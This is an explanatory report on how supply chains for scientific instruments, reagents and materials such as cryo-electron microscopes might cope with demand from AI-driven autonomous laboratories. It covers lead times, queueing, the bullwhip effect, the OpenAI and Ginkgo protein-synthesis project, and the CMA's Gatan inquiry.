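# Supply chains for scientific instruments, reagents and specialized materials under rapid demand growth

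## What do laboratories buy, and what sets how fast a supplier can deliver more?

Research laboratories buy almost everything they use, including microscopes, magnets, gloves, solvents and metal, from specialist firms. Those firms buy parts and materials from other firms, which have their own suppliers, and together they form a supply chain. Often only a few companies make a given instrument or material, and sometimes only one does. This works well enough while demand changes slowly. When demand jumps or a firm in the chain stops producing, the lead time (the time from placing an order to receiving the goods) grows, and experiments stop until the goods arrive.

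AI systems now propose hypotheses and design experiments, and can do so faster than people. But *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026), a proposal for software that lets AI agents run laboratory equipment, points out that testing any hypothesis eventually means operating real instruments. If ideas come faster than the equipment and chemicals needed to test them, physical supply may set the pace of research. A shortage of skilled staff may limit research first, though. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) described laboratory work as surprisingly "artisan", full of hands-on skill and improvisation, and a laboratory without enough skilled staff will use up its supplies more slowly.

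### Four kinds of purchase

Durable instruments, such as lasers, are machines that a laboratory keeps for years. Consumables, such as gloves, are disposable items. Reagents, such as the solvent acetone, are chemical or biological substances that an experiment uses up. Raw materials, such as copper, are the metals, gases and plastics used to make other products.

All four ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Physics Today's *Supply-chain issues compound research slowdowns* (2022) includes an example of each. A physicist at Rice University ordered an ultraviolet laser that normally takes three or four months to arrive, and the maker quoted ten or eleven. A clean-room manager at Northwestern University began buying whatever protective clothing was available. Two university nanotechnology laboratories full of expensive machines nearly shut for lack of acetone, which costs little, so price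 was a poor guide to importance. At the University of Rochester, a group that used graphene on copper tape had to pay 30% more for graphene on a polymer tape because the vendor was having trouble getting copper.

The four kinds respond differently to growth. A laboratory that doubles the number of experiments it runs immediately needs twice the acetone and roughly twice the gloves, but it does not need a second microscope until the first has no free hours left. The effect on instrument orders therefore depends on utilisation, the share of available hours in which an instrument does useful work. A new laboratory, however, has to buy a full set of instruments before its first experiment. As a first approximation, demand for instruments scales with the number of laboratories, and demand for consumables and reagents with the number of experiments.

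Demand for some raw materials, such as aluminium for vacuum chambers, follows instrument building, while demand for others, such as the silica wafers that researchers etch, follows experiments. The liquid helium that cools a magnet fits neither pattern very well, because some of it boils off whether or not anybody is using the magnet.

### Surge capacity and expansion

A supplier with more orders than it can fill can get more output from its existing plants, for example by adding shifts. This extra output is called surge capacity. The supplier can also expand, which requires new plants, machines or trained staff.

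American official statistics contain a similar distinction. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Instructions for the Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2005) define "full production capability" as the most a plant could reasonably expect to make with the machinery already in place, on a realistic work schedule. For a second, higher figure, which covers a national emergency, managers estimate what the plant could sustain for a year or more while running as close as possible to round the clock, or 168 hours a week. A plant that works a single 40-hour shift each week therefore has about three times as many unused hours as working hours, while a plant that already runs round the clock has no unused hours.

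Both figures are theoretical ceilings, because the Bureau tells managers to assume that labour and materials are fully available. In a real surge they may not be. In January 2020 the largest American maker of surgical masks offered to restart four mothballed production lines for N95 masks, but the federal government showed little interest. According to Georgia Tech, the firm raised production a few months later, when the Texas National Guard helped to staff the existing lines for 24-hour operation.

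To expand, a supplier also needs a building, production machines, parts from other firms, skilled assemblers, quality approval for what the new line makes, and engineers to install the finished product at the customer's site.

The building is the best measured of these. Using reports of new plants in newspapers and trade journals, Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time-To-Build*, found an average construction time of around two years in most industries. This is measured from when a company announces the plant, so it excludes the months or years the company spent deciding to build.

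Machines and parts can take longer to obtain than the building takes to construct. The clearest current example is chip-manufacturing tools, which, like many scientific instruments, are precision machines that depend on specialised parts. *半导体设备交期翻倍，一石激起千层浪* (俊熹, 2026), a Chinese trade analysis, reported that by late July lead times at the five largest toolmakers had grown to between one and a half and two times their previous length, so a tool that used to take six months took about a year. The main obstacle was the supply of high-precision parts rather than the toolmakers' own factories, and the firms that make those parts need two to three years to add capacity. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) reported that by September some toolmakers faced waits that long for critical parts.

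Laboratory instruments also contain ordinary electronics, which AI may already be making harder to get. Jay Liu (2026), in *Chip lead times extend as cloud AI squeezes capacity*, put the wait for some Analog Devices chips at six months and for STMicroelectronics microcontrollers at 52 weeks. Wang (2026), in *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch*, reported that makers of chip-testing equipment ran severely short of processors and programmable chips as data centres strained the supply. If instrument makers face the same shortages, AI could lengthen the wait for equipment such as microscopes even before it increases demand for them.

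The supply of skilled assemblers is harder to quantify. The people best able to train new assemblers are usually those already building the product, so output may even fall while a firm is hiring. Quality approval also takes time for customers. When Daeyeon Lee's group at the University of Pennsylvania could not get PDMS, a cheap silicone rubber for making miniature fluid channels, students found similar rubbers, tested them and wrote new protocols. The substitutes worked, but Lee told Physics Today that he expected questions about them when the group tried to publish.

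Installation is the last step, and the usual definition of lead time excludes it. A dilution refrigerator, which cools samples to a fraction of a degree above absolute zero, reached the University of Washington before the pandemic but sat unused for months until technicians from its Finnish supplier could enter the United States to assemble it.

A firm can work on most of these things at once, but some steps must wait for others, and this lengthens the schedule. Nobody can train on a machine until it arrives, or approve a production line's output until the line is running.

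### How a queue grows

While a supplier is still expanding, its customers wait. The orders that it has accepted and not yet delivered are its backlog, and the length of the wait follows from simple division:

waiting time = backlog / output

If a maker ships 100 instruments a year and has unfilled orders for 75, a new customer waits 75/100 of a year, or nine months. As long as 100 new orders arrive each year, the backlog and the wait stay the same.

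If orders then rise to 200 a year while output stays at 100, the backlog grows by 100 instruments a year. That is a year's output, so each year of delay in raising output adds a year to the wait. After one year the backlog is 175 and the wait is 175/100 = 1.75 years, or 21 months. After two years the backlog is 275 and the wait is 33 months.

The formula is related to Little's law, a theorem about queues. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) states it as L = λW, where L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. In one of the paper's examples, a chip factory starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress, so a wafer takes 45 days on average to get through. The theorem holds regardless of the order in which items are processed. In its usual form, it requires a steady state, in which arrivals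 and output are equal, so either rate can be used in the formula.

When a queue is growing, dividing the backlog by yearly orders instead of yearly output gives a very different wait. Dividing the backlog of 175 by the 200 yearly orders gives ten and a half months, which is right only if the maker doubles its output immediately. Dividing by current output gives the right wait only if the maker serves customers in turn and keeps output steady until the new order reaches the front.

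Outsiders can seldom see a full order book, but many makers publish a book-to-bill ratio, the value of new orders divided by the value of goods billed. When the ratio is above 1, the backlog is growing. According to AlphaStreet's transcript of an investor call, Bruker, a large instrument maker, said the ratio for its scientific instruments passed 1.0 in the third quarter of 2025 for the first time in several quarters, which means the backlog for those instruments had not been growing earlier in the year. Bruker added that one quarter was too early to call a trend.

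### One missing part

Makers often don't control their own output, although the queue formula assumes that they do. In *Plan Ahead to Buy Lab Equipment*, Peroff, who helps manage stock at the instrument maker Pine Research Instrumentation, gives the example of a one-litre bottle of sulphuric acid. The acid, glass bottle, yellow plastic cap, label and packaging each come from a different source. If the cap supplier runs out of caps, perhaps because it is waiting for yellow ink, the acid supplier cannot ship, however much acid it has.

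That chain fails even though it is only three firms long. The number of separate items that must all arrive is what matters. If an instrument has 100 parts, and each independently has a 99% chance of arriving on time, there is only a 37% chance that they all will.

An instrument maker can usually buy a common part from another seller, but not a sole-source part, which only one firm supplies at the required quality. Lake Shore Cryotronics, an Ohio company that makes instruments for monitoring temperature and magnetic fields, told Physics Today that it had many "single-source critical components". Its longtime supplier of alumina probe blades, which go into systems that can cost $200,000, shut down when the owner caught COVID-19. A freeze in Texas disrupted its main source of epoxy for sensors. Neither event was related to demand, so sole-source parts are a risk even when demand is not growing.

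The same dependence continues after an instrument is sold. When a bonding machine broke in the clean room that Lee's group used in Pennsylvania, the vendor found the fault but could not get the parts to fix it. Two researchers began driving their half-finished devices about 320 kilometres to another university, so work that had taken an hour took a week.

A maker can hold more stock, redesign the product around another part, or pay a second firm to learn to make the original part. Peroff speculates that companies that kept more inventory suffered less in the pandemic, but Peroff's employer sells the equipment.

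### Orders that overstate demand

Shortages can also lead laboratories to stockpile. The Rochester group that switched to polymer tape bought extra in case supplies stayed scarce. This is sensible for one laboratory, but when many do it, the supplier's orders rise even if the laboratories are doing no more research than before.

When a supplier shares out scarce stock in proportion to orders, laboratories have an incentive to order more than they need. In a simple example, ten laboratories each need 10 boxes and the supplier has 50. If they all order what they need, each gets 5. If one orders 20, it gets about 9 and the others get about 4.5. So all of them order 20, and each gets 5 again, but the supplier has orders for 200 boxes when the laboratories need only 100.

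*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printers when it could not make enough of them. Orders surged, and managers could not tell real demand from phantom orders that resellers had placed to get a bigger share. When the rationing ended, many resellers cancelled their orders, and excess stock and unneeded capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

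The name "bullwhip effect" covers the wider pattern, in which orders swing more than sales do and the swings grow at each step up the chain. Other researchers had put it down to poor judgement. In a companion paper, *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), the same three authors proved that perfectly rational buyers produce it too. One of their proofs concerns forecasting. A buyer who sees sales rise expects part of the rise to last, and so orders enough to replace what went out plus something for the higher sales to come. Let ρ be the share of a rise that carries over into the next period, and v the number of periods that delivery takes. Then, for ρ between 0 and 1, their result amounts to:

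variance of orders / variance of sales = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2)) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.8, the variance of orders is 1.6 times that of sales if delivery is immediate and 7.8 times if delivery takes ten periods. Long delivery times make orders a less reliable guide to sales. The next firm up the chain sees only those orders, and it will exaggerate the swings again if it forecasts in the same way.

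Microcontroller buyers placed orders early in the first half of 2026 as prices rose and delivery slowed, though Angel Liu (2026), in *MCU lead times stretch, but industry holds the line*, saw no repeat of the pandemic rush.

Suppliers can partly protect themselves against inflated orders by allocating each customer a set share of its usual volume, so that customers gain nothing by ordering more than they need. Lee and colleagues report that General Motors and Texas Instruments allocated scarce products by past sales. This rule would suit established laboratories better than new ones, which have no past purchases to go by. Lee and colleagues also advise manufacturers to look beyond orders to sales at the far end of the chain. For scientific goods, that would mean looking at the experiments laboratories run and the hours their instruments operate, which aren't recorded in a supplier's order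 book.

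## How much equipment and material would AI-driven research demand?

In autonomous laboratories, robots carry out experiments, and an AI system may choose which ones to run. These laboratories automatically record their experiments and instrument hours. Their owners publish only some of the numbers, but the published ones give a first idea of what AI-driven research would use.

### What autonomous laboratories run and buy

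Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that sells laboratory automation and runs experiments for customers, calls its Nebula laboratory the largest of this kind in the world. Nebula consists of carts along a shared track, each holding one instrument, such as a centrifuge, and a robot arm to load it. On the company's August earnings call (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026), chief executive Jason Kelly said that Nebula had 105 carts. It ran about 30 different protocols on an average day, or more than 100 counting repeats. Ginkgo had recently doubled Nebula's size by connecting and debugging 50 new carts in about three weeks, not counting the time it took to build them.

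This growth brought instrument makers little business. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported buying only $4.6 million of property and equipment in the first half of 2026, down from $7.7 million a year earlier. The company is moving most of its work from manual laboratories to Nebula, so it may have filled many of the new carts with instruments it already owned.

A customer starting from nothing has to buy much more. Ginkgo has begun work on a $47 million autonomous laboratory with 97 instruments for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab. That is about $485,000 per instrument, presumably including the carts, robot arms and software. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that the drug maker Novo is also buying an autonomous laboratory for its new site in Waltham, Massachusetts.

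Lila Sciences, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is building what it calls AI Science Factories, where AI-controlled instruments run experiments continuously. Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) reported that Lila had raised $550 million and had just leased 235,500 square feet (about 21,900 square metres) in Cambridge. Fierce Biotech's *Flagship's Lila Sciences lands $235M to expand AI-powered autonomous research labs* mentions plans for facilities in Boston, San Francisco and London. According to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*, the company was in talks in June 2026 to raise about $2 billion more, though the terms were not final. Newsroom America reported on 1 December that Amazon would commit up to $100 million to a programme that uses Lila's robots to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials.

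Others are following. Kevin Weil, a former head of science at OpenAI, started Warp Sciences with $215 million to build an automated American laboratory for drug chemistry (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). The Chinese robotics firm MegaRobo raised $200 million in November (Dotson, 2026, *China-based AI robotics biotech firm MegaRobo raises $200M to accelerate scientific discovery*). The AI developer Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*).

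The largest sums come from governments. According to Ginkgo, American investment through the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to research, is $5 billion, and the National Science Foundation's spending on a network of remotely operated "cloud labs" is about $400 million. Ginkgo has a financial interest in these programmes, since Caltech, Northwestern and the University of Maryland have each used foundation money to order a laboratory from it.

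At the Pacific Northwest price, $5 billion would buy about 10,000 instruments, but some of it will presumably pay for computing and staff. The $965 million that Lila, Warp and MegaRobo have raised would buy about 2,000 at most. Kelly told investors that drug companies spend $60 to $80 billion a year on laboratory research and the US National Institutes of Health another $40 billion, with more than 95% of it going to manual work. By those figures, the three start-ups have raised about 1% of one year's spending. AI-driven laboratories are therefore still too small to strain the supply of most instruments, although a few large orders could matter to a maker that ships only dozens of machines a year.

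### The OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment

The best public record of what an autonomous laboratory uses comes from a six-month project by OpenAI and Ginkgo. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how they used GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, to look for a cheaper way to make protein without living cells. In this method, called cell-free protein synthesis, researchers add DNA to lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, and the mixture makes whatever protein the DNA encodes. The mixture also needs amino acids, salts, an energy source and other ingredients, which affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to guess. The researchers tested recipes by making a green fluorescent protein, whose glow shows how much of it a mixture has made.

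GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, each holding 20 microlitres of mixture. A plate had room for 78 recipes, at four wells each, plus controls. Software rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots then dispensed the liquids, left the plates to react for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round, while people prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines.

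| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results or examples |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 had the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 had web access, analysis software and a paper on the record recipe; staff had improved the DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as round 4 |
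| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | An expert-written rubric ranked the designs |

The six rounds used 480 plates in total. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 recipes for these rounds, slightly more than the sum of their counts for each round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes more than 36,000 recipes and 580 plates to the six rounds. In Smith and colleagues' paper, those larger numbers cover everything the team ran in six months, or about 22 plates and 1,400 recipes a week.

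Both accounts give the same savings. The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which Olsen and colleagues set in 2025. The recipe also made 27% more protein per litre. The cost of what the paper calls reagents fell by 57%, from $60 to $26 a gram.

That last figure excludes the lysate and DNA, which experiments also use up. These two made up more than 90% of the cost of the old recipe and account for $242 of the $276 saved per gram of protein. The new recipe needs about a third less lysate and 55% less DNA per gram.

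GPT-5 was responsible for only part of this. The team put the same amount of lysate and DNA in every well, using less than the old recipe did, and the model chose the other ingredients. The biggest improvement came in round 4, when GPT-5 got its new tools and the paper on the record recipe, but staff had also just switched to a different DNA design and a better lysate. No comparison separates the effects of these changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the project's limitations significant. One is that the team optimised recipes for a single protein. When it tried one of the new recipes on twelve others, only six appeared on a standard gel test.

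The record prices also come from two-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen than in the small wells that robots use. In those wells, the $422 recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with 3.04 in the tubes, so a gram would cost about $4,400. Another new recipe, which costs $430 a gram in tubes, made 0.72 grams per litre in the wells, which works out at about $1,800 a gram. The old recipe would cost about $6,700 a gram in the wells. The saving may therefore be greater for robotic laboratories than the headline figure, although measurements in the wells varied a lot and the old recipe's yield is an estimate.

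The experiment used little material. The 580 test plates held at most 4.5 litres of mixture, which would cost about $7,500 at the old recipe's price of $1,676 a litre. The early recipes may have cost more, and the robots need spare liquid to dispense from. Each test plate had its own source plate for the variable ingredients, so the team probably used at least 1,160 plates.

Smith and colleagues state that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, are the main cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. This is hard to reconcile with their own project, since more than 40 Ginkgo employees co-wrote the paper. The claim may hold for routine work once people have set up the system.

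AI may also change which goods laboratories want. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional reagents, and the best recipes included several of them. It also suggested enzymes, but the team couldn't buy most of them from any supplier.

### How experiments turn into orders

Companies like to publish the number of experiments they have run, but that number is a poor guide to what they bought. Litres of reagent, numbers of plates and hours of instrument time are more useful for estimating demand. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project could count as six, 580 or 36,000 experiments, or almost 150,000 if every data point counts. Lila has said its first factory ran hundreds of thousands of experiments, according to BiopharmaTrend. If each was a single well, 300,000 would fit on fewer than 800 plates.

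For reagents, the calculation is:

reagents used = number of experiments × reagents per experiment

AI can increase the number of experiments and reduce the cost of materials for each one. In the protein project, the cheapest new recipe costs about 23% less per litre than the old one, so a laboratory that fills over 30% more wells still spends more on ingredients. By OpenAI's account, an autonomous laboratory can complete thousands of reactions while people working by hand would finish only dozens. If the real difference is close to that, the saving would make little difference to total spending.

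A manufacturer that already knows its recipe, by contrast, pays 40% less per gram, so its spending on ingredients rises only if it makes at least 65% more protein. The efficiency gain could therefore reduce manufacturers' demand for ingredients even while demand from research grows.

Laboratories have less room to save on consumables. Improving a recipe or using cheaper ingredients doesn't reduce the number of plates or pipette tips required. A laboratory can run smaller reactions on plates with more wells, but the protein project showed that a recipe may behave differently in a smaller well.

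Demand for instruments rises more slowly, because a laboratory can first run the ones it has for more hours each week. Kelly argues for automation on the grounds that a technician works only about 40 of the week's 168 hours. An instrument that runs for all 168 does 4.2 times as much work. If each hour of work uses the same amount of reagents, the laboratory's reagent use also rises 4.2 times before it orders a second instrument.

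Kelly's 40 hours are a technician's working week, not a measurement of how long the instruments run. Some instruments stand idle for much of that week and could take on more extra work than the figure implies, while others already process samples overnight and could take on less. An instrument that already runs 120 hours a week can do at most 1.4 times as much. A national average would therefore be a poor guide to which instruments run short first.

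Nor can a laboratory use all 168 hours. Machines need maintenance, and queues become long before a machine is fully busy. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one machine serves jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If u is the utilisation, then:

average wait before a job starts = average job length × u / (1 − u)

At 50% utilisation, a job waits as long as an average job takes. At 80% it waits four times as long, and at 95% nineteen times as long. A laboratory that caps utilisation at 80% gets about 134 hours a week from its instrument, or 3.4 times the original 40.

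An autonomous laboratory is harder to schedule than this, since one protocol may need several instruments at particular times. Kelly described Nebula's schedule as a jigsaw puzzle, in which each new job has to fit around the others. In the protein project, some plates stayed in the incubator longer than the planned 20 hours when the laboratory was busy. The busiest instrument can hold up all the others, so a laboratory may need a second one of that type even when most of its equipment still has free hours.

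Longer hours also wear machines out sooner. A pump that lasts 10,000 hours of use needs replacing after nearly five years at 40 hours a week, but after 14 months at 168 hours a week. Even if laboratories buy no additional instruments, they will need spare parts and service engineers more often.

Automation also creates demand for equipment. A laboratory that keeps all its old instruments still has to buy robot arms, tracks and liquid dispensers. Ginkgo's system handles samples in standard plates, so an instrument has to accept those plates, fit on a cart and be controlled by software. Some makers are adapting their products. Araceli Biosciences (2026), for example, announced in October that it was integrating its cell-imaging machine into Nebula. Samples that don't fit in a plate, such as large pieces of metal, need different robots.

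### Would laboratories run that many more experiments?

AI systems generate plenty of ideas to test. During the protein project, GPT-5 suggested so many new reagents that Smith and colleagues asked it to rank them before they bought those that were commercially available.

But a hypothesis adds to demand for equipment only if a laboratory tests it, and a laboratory might lack the staff or the money to do so. AI also makes hypotheses easy to produce, so a longer list may include more that nobody would think worth testing.

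Better simulation could remove the need for some experiments. Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, is leading an effort to train AI models that predict how cells respond to interventions, so that researchers can answer biological questions on a computer. But these models need measurements to learn from, so developing them will require a great many experiments over the next few years. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced that the organisation and its partners were committing $1.8 billion in funding, data, computation and measurement technology. The US Department of Energy alone will put more than $500 million over five years into laboratory measurement, modelling and computation.

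AI might also need fewer experiments because it chooses them better. The protein project partly supports this, since round 4 brought a large improvement with only a third as many plates as round 1. But the last round used 128 plates. When experiments become more productive, researchers may well run more of them.

Money is a firmer limit, since a laboratory on a fixed budget cannot buy more materials even if an AI system generates more ideas for experiments. Instrument sales have been weak since 2023. Ginkgo lost $57 million from continuing operations in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue was 48% lower than a year earlier. Investors and governments are funding much of the present growth in the hope of later results, and they could withdraw that funding.

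Robots have not removed the need for staff, either. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock, with graduate students on call to repair faults. In the protein project, people wrote all the protocols for the robots, tested how well the robots dispensed each reagent, and changed the stock solutions that caused trouble. A laboratory without enough of these people would leave its instruments idle at night, however many experiments the AI system had designed.

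In medicine, clinical trials set a further limit. AI can multiply the number of candidate drugs, but each still has to be tested in people, which takes years and costs far more than the early chemistry. A company that can afford three trials gains something from choosing among 300 candidates instead of 30, but expanding the list to 3,000 probably adds much less.

Some of the new laboratories will also take over work now done elsewhere. Warp wants to bring to the United States the drug chemistry that companies now send to China, and Ginkgo is competing with the Chinese firm WuXi for drug-testing work. Moving an experiment to another country doesn't increase the world's use of reagents, but it does increase instrument orders, because the new laboratory needs a full set while the old one keeps its own.

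Kelly expects automation to expand research enormously, and compares it to computing. IBM claimed in a 1952 advertisement that its calculating machine could do the work of 150 engineers, but the number of engineering jobs later grew because cheap calculation had many more uses than anyone had expected. Cheap experiments might also have many unexpected uses. However, a computer can do billions of calculations without using up materials, while each new plate of experiments requires manufacturers to make more plastic and reagents.

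## Who makes cryo-electron microscopes, and how fast could output rise?

Cryo-electron microscopes sell in such small numbers that a few dozen extra orders could lengthen the wait for every buyer. They image flash-frozen molecules with a beam of electrons and can show the shape of a protein almost atom by atom. Drug companies use them to see how a medicine fits its target.

Cryo-electron microscopes are still needed even though AI programs such as AlphaFold now predict protein shapes. Jeff Lengyel, a marketing director at the American maker Thermo Fisher, says a predicted shape can be right overall while the exact positions of the amino acids vary a lot (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *How Thermo Fisher’s Glacios 3 aims to broaden access to cryo-EM*). Lengyel's job is to sell microscopes, but *Structure determination by cryoEM at 100 keV* also found that prediction had sped up experimental work,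 not replaced it.

### From the electron source to the detector

A cryo-electron microscope is a type of transmission electron microscope, which sends a beam of electrons through the sample. Researchers freeze a protein solution into a film of ice thin enough for the electrons to cross. The beam quickly damages the molecules, so each picture has to use few electrons and comes out faint and noisy. Software then combines many thousands of pictures of the same kind of molecule, seen from different angles, into a three-dimensional structure.

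The beam starts at the electron source, or gun. In better machines, a strong electric field pulls electrons off a sharp tip, producing a narrow, uniform beam. Cheaper guns heat a crystal of lanthanum hexaboride to release electrons. A voltage of 300 kilovolts (kV) in the most expensive microscopes, and 200 or 100 kV in cheaper ones, then accelerates the electrons. Thermo Fisher and its Japanese rival JEOL both fit their own guns. Thermo Fisher got much of its expertise by buying FEI, which, according to BOM's *Brabant's High Tech gem Thermo Fisher Scientific makes the tiniest life details*, had worked on electron sources and columns since 1971.

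The column below the gun contains magnetic lenses, which are coils that bend the beam. One set focuses the beam onto the sample, the objective lens forms an image, and further lenses magnify it. These lenses are the microscope makers' own speciality. Flaws in the objective lens limit how much detail the microscope can show.

A cold stage keeps the sample close to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196 °C, so that the ice doesn't change during imaging. Expensive machines also have an autoloader, a robot that stores up to 12 frozen samples and moves them into the beam. On simpler machines, a researcher inserts each sample by hand on a cooled rod. *High-resolution single-particle imaging at 100–200 keV with the Gatan Alpine*, a 2024 paper about a new detector, names the autoloader as one reason high-end microscopes cost so much.

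Some electrons lose energy on their way through the ice and blur the picture. An energy filter removes them using a magnetic field, which bends slower electrons more sharply than faster ones, and a slit that lets only the fast ones through. JEOL builds its filter into the column, while the American firm Gatan makes one that fits underneath it.

The last component is the direct electron detector, which has a chip that records the electrons themselves. Ordinary cameras for electron microscopes first turn the electrons into light, which loses detail. A direct detector can therefore get a usable picture from the few electrons that a frozen protein can withstand.

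### The Gatan inquiry

The fullest public account of who makes these parts comes from a merger inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In April 2018 Thermo Fisher agreed to buy Gatan from Roper Technologies for about $925 million, and the CMA investigated how the deal would affect other microscope makers.

According to the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Thermo Fisher Scientific Inc. of the electron microscope peripherals* (2019), Thermo Fisher had 60–70% of world sales of transmission electron microscopes in 2017, JEOL had 20–30% and Hitachi had 5–10%. Thermo Fisher's share of microscopes sold with a filter was 80–90%. Gatan was the only independent firm selling filters to microscope makers. It also made direct detectors, and the only other makers were Thermo Fisher, which didn't sell its detectors to rivals, and Direct Electron, a small American company.

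JEOL and Hitachi therefore depended on Gatan. Microscopes earn more profit than filters or detectors, so the CMA reasoned that Thermo Fisher could gain by refusing to sell its rivals Gatan's parts, or by selling them on worse terms, if enough customers then bought Thermo Fisher microscopes instead. Thermo Fisher had signed long-term supply contracts with both rivals to address this concern, but the CMA replied that companies can renegotiate contracts and that a weaker party may be afraid to enforce them.

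The CMA asked how long other firms would need to start making the same parts, because the merger would have mattered less if they could do so quickly. One company said a maker of ordinary cameras would need 4 to 6 years to produce a direct detector, and another said "at least 5 to 10 years". The CMA's provisional findings, *Anticipated acquisition by Thermo Fisher Scientific Inc of Gatan* (2019), give more estimates from named organisations.

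| Organisation | Experience in 2019 | Time to develop a direct detector | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Electron | Already sold direct detectors | About 4 years for a new model | Several million pounds for its existing cameras |
| TVIPS | Made ordinary cameras | 3 to 4 years to rival Gatan's best | About $4 million |
| Rutherford Appleton Laboratory | Had worked with Thermo Fisher on detectors | 3 to 4 years | About £2 million |
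| Medical Research Council | Had worked with Thermo Fisher on detectors | 5 to 10 years | No figure published |
| Dectris | About to launch its first electron camera | At least 5 years | About £3 million |

Thermo Fisher and Roper gave a shorter time, which the CMA kept confidential. Both sides had reason to skew their answers, because quick entry would have helped the merger win approval and some rivals wanted to block it. The CMA gave most weight to evidence from the two British research bodies, which had helped develop Thermo Fisher's detectors. It concluded that a newcomer might need up to eight years and more than $5 million to match the detectors already on sale.

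That isn't much money. *Cryo-electron microscopy*, a 2019 account of how four Scottish universities set up a shared facility, puts the cost of equipping one such laboratory at about £6 million. Know-how, patents and software are harder to get. Direct Electron was first with the technology but struggled to sell it. It told the CMA that the camera was becoming less important than how well it worked with the microscope's software, which an outsider can't arrange without the microscope maker's help.

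Filters took about as long to develop. The German firm CEOS already had ten years of relevant knowledge when it decided in 2016 to develop one, and it expected its first commercial sales in 2021. CEOS also told the CMA that it could make only 25 to 30 filters a year and didn't intend to expand. The world market was 100 to 120 filters a year.

Thermo Fisher abandoned the purchase in June 2019, while the CMA was still consulting on its findings (CMA, *Thermo Fisher/Roper abandon deal*), so the CMA never published a final report.

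### What has changed since 2019

Later in 2019 Roper sold Gatan to AMETEK, an American group that doesn't make transmission electron microscopes, so Gatan has no microscope business of its own to favour. Thermo Fisher, the market leader, went on to develop its own filter. Its brochure for the Krios 5, the 300 kV flagship it launched in 2025, lists the company's own gun, filter and direct detector, so Thermo Fisher can build its best microscope without Gatan.

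JEOL's *Sales Launch of the CRYO ARM™ 300S and CRYO ARM™ 200S* (2026) announces two new cryo-electron microscopes with a JEOL gun, filter and autoloader, but the specification it gives doesn't include a detector. JEOL made no direct detectors at the time of the inquiry and probably still buys them from other companies.

More companies now sell transmission electron microscopes. Thermo Fisher and Roper had told the CMA that the Czech company Tescan, which then made scanning microscopes, was developing a basic transmission model. Tescan's range included transmission microscopes by July 2026, when the Japanese instrument maker Shimadzu (2026) explained why it was buying the company. A conference page from Peking University also lists them among the products of the Chinese company CIQTEK. China has strong reasons to want its own supply. According to *China enters hi-tech imaging race with new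 core electron microscope*, a press report on a Chinese 120 kV model, a state newspaper had named these microscopes among 35 "choke point" technologies, and the country spent 3 billion yuan on importing 300 of them in 2022. But to turn a basic transmission microscope into a complete cryo-electron microscope, its maker still has to add a cold stage and a direct detector, and persuade cautious buyers that the whole system works.

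Cheaper machines may matter more. *Structure determination by cryoEM at 100 keV* describes a microscope designed specifically for frozen proteins, with a new 100 kV gun, objective lens and detector. Its designers estimated that such a machine could cost a tenth as much as current models, and said it solved structures with less time and effort than their own 300 kV microscopes. Thermo Fisher has sold a 100 kV model, the Tundra, since about 2020. An upgraded 200 kV microscope can also now show individual atoms, which once required 300 kV, so the most expensive machines have lost part of their advantage.

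Laboratories can convert microscopes they already own. *High-resolution cryo-EM using a common LaB6 120-keV electron microscope* (2025) describes adding a direct detector to a standard 120 kV microscope that had the cheaper, heated type of electron gun and a hand-inserted sample holder. The converted microscope reached a resolution of 2.65 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre) on apoferritin, a rigid protein often used as a test. On haemoglobin, which is smaller, it reached only 4.33 ångströms, too coarse to place most atoms with confidence. A converted microscope would be useful for identifying samples worth taking to a better one.

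### How many microscopes the factories build

There seems to be no public count of the cryo-electron microscopes built each year, and no set of market shares newer than the one for 2017. Sales of energy filters give a rough idea of the scale, since the CMA reported that most high-end transmission microscopes have one. If customers worldwide bought 100 to 120 filters a year around 2019, they probably bought between 100 and 240 high-end microscopes a year, some of them for studying metals or computer chips.

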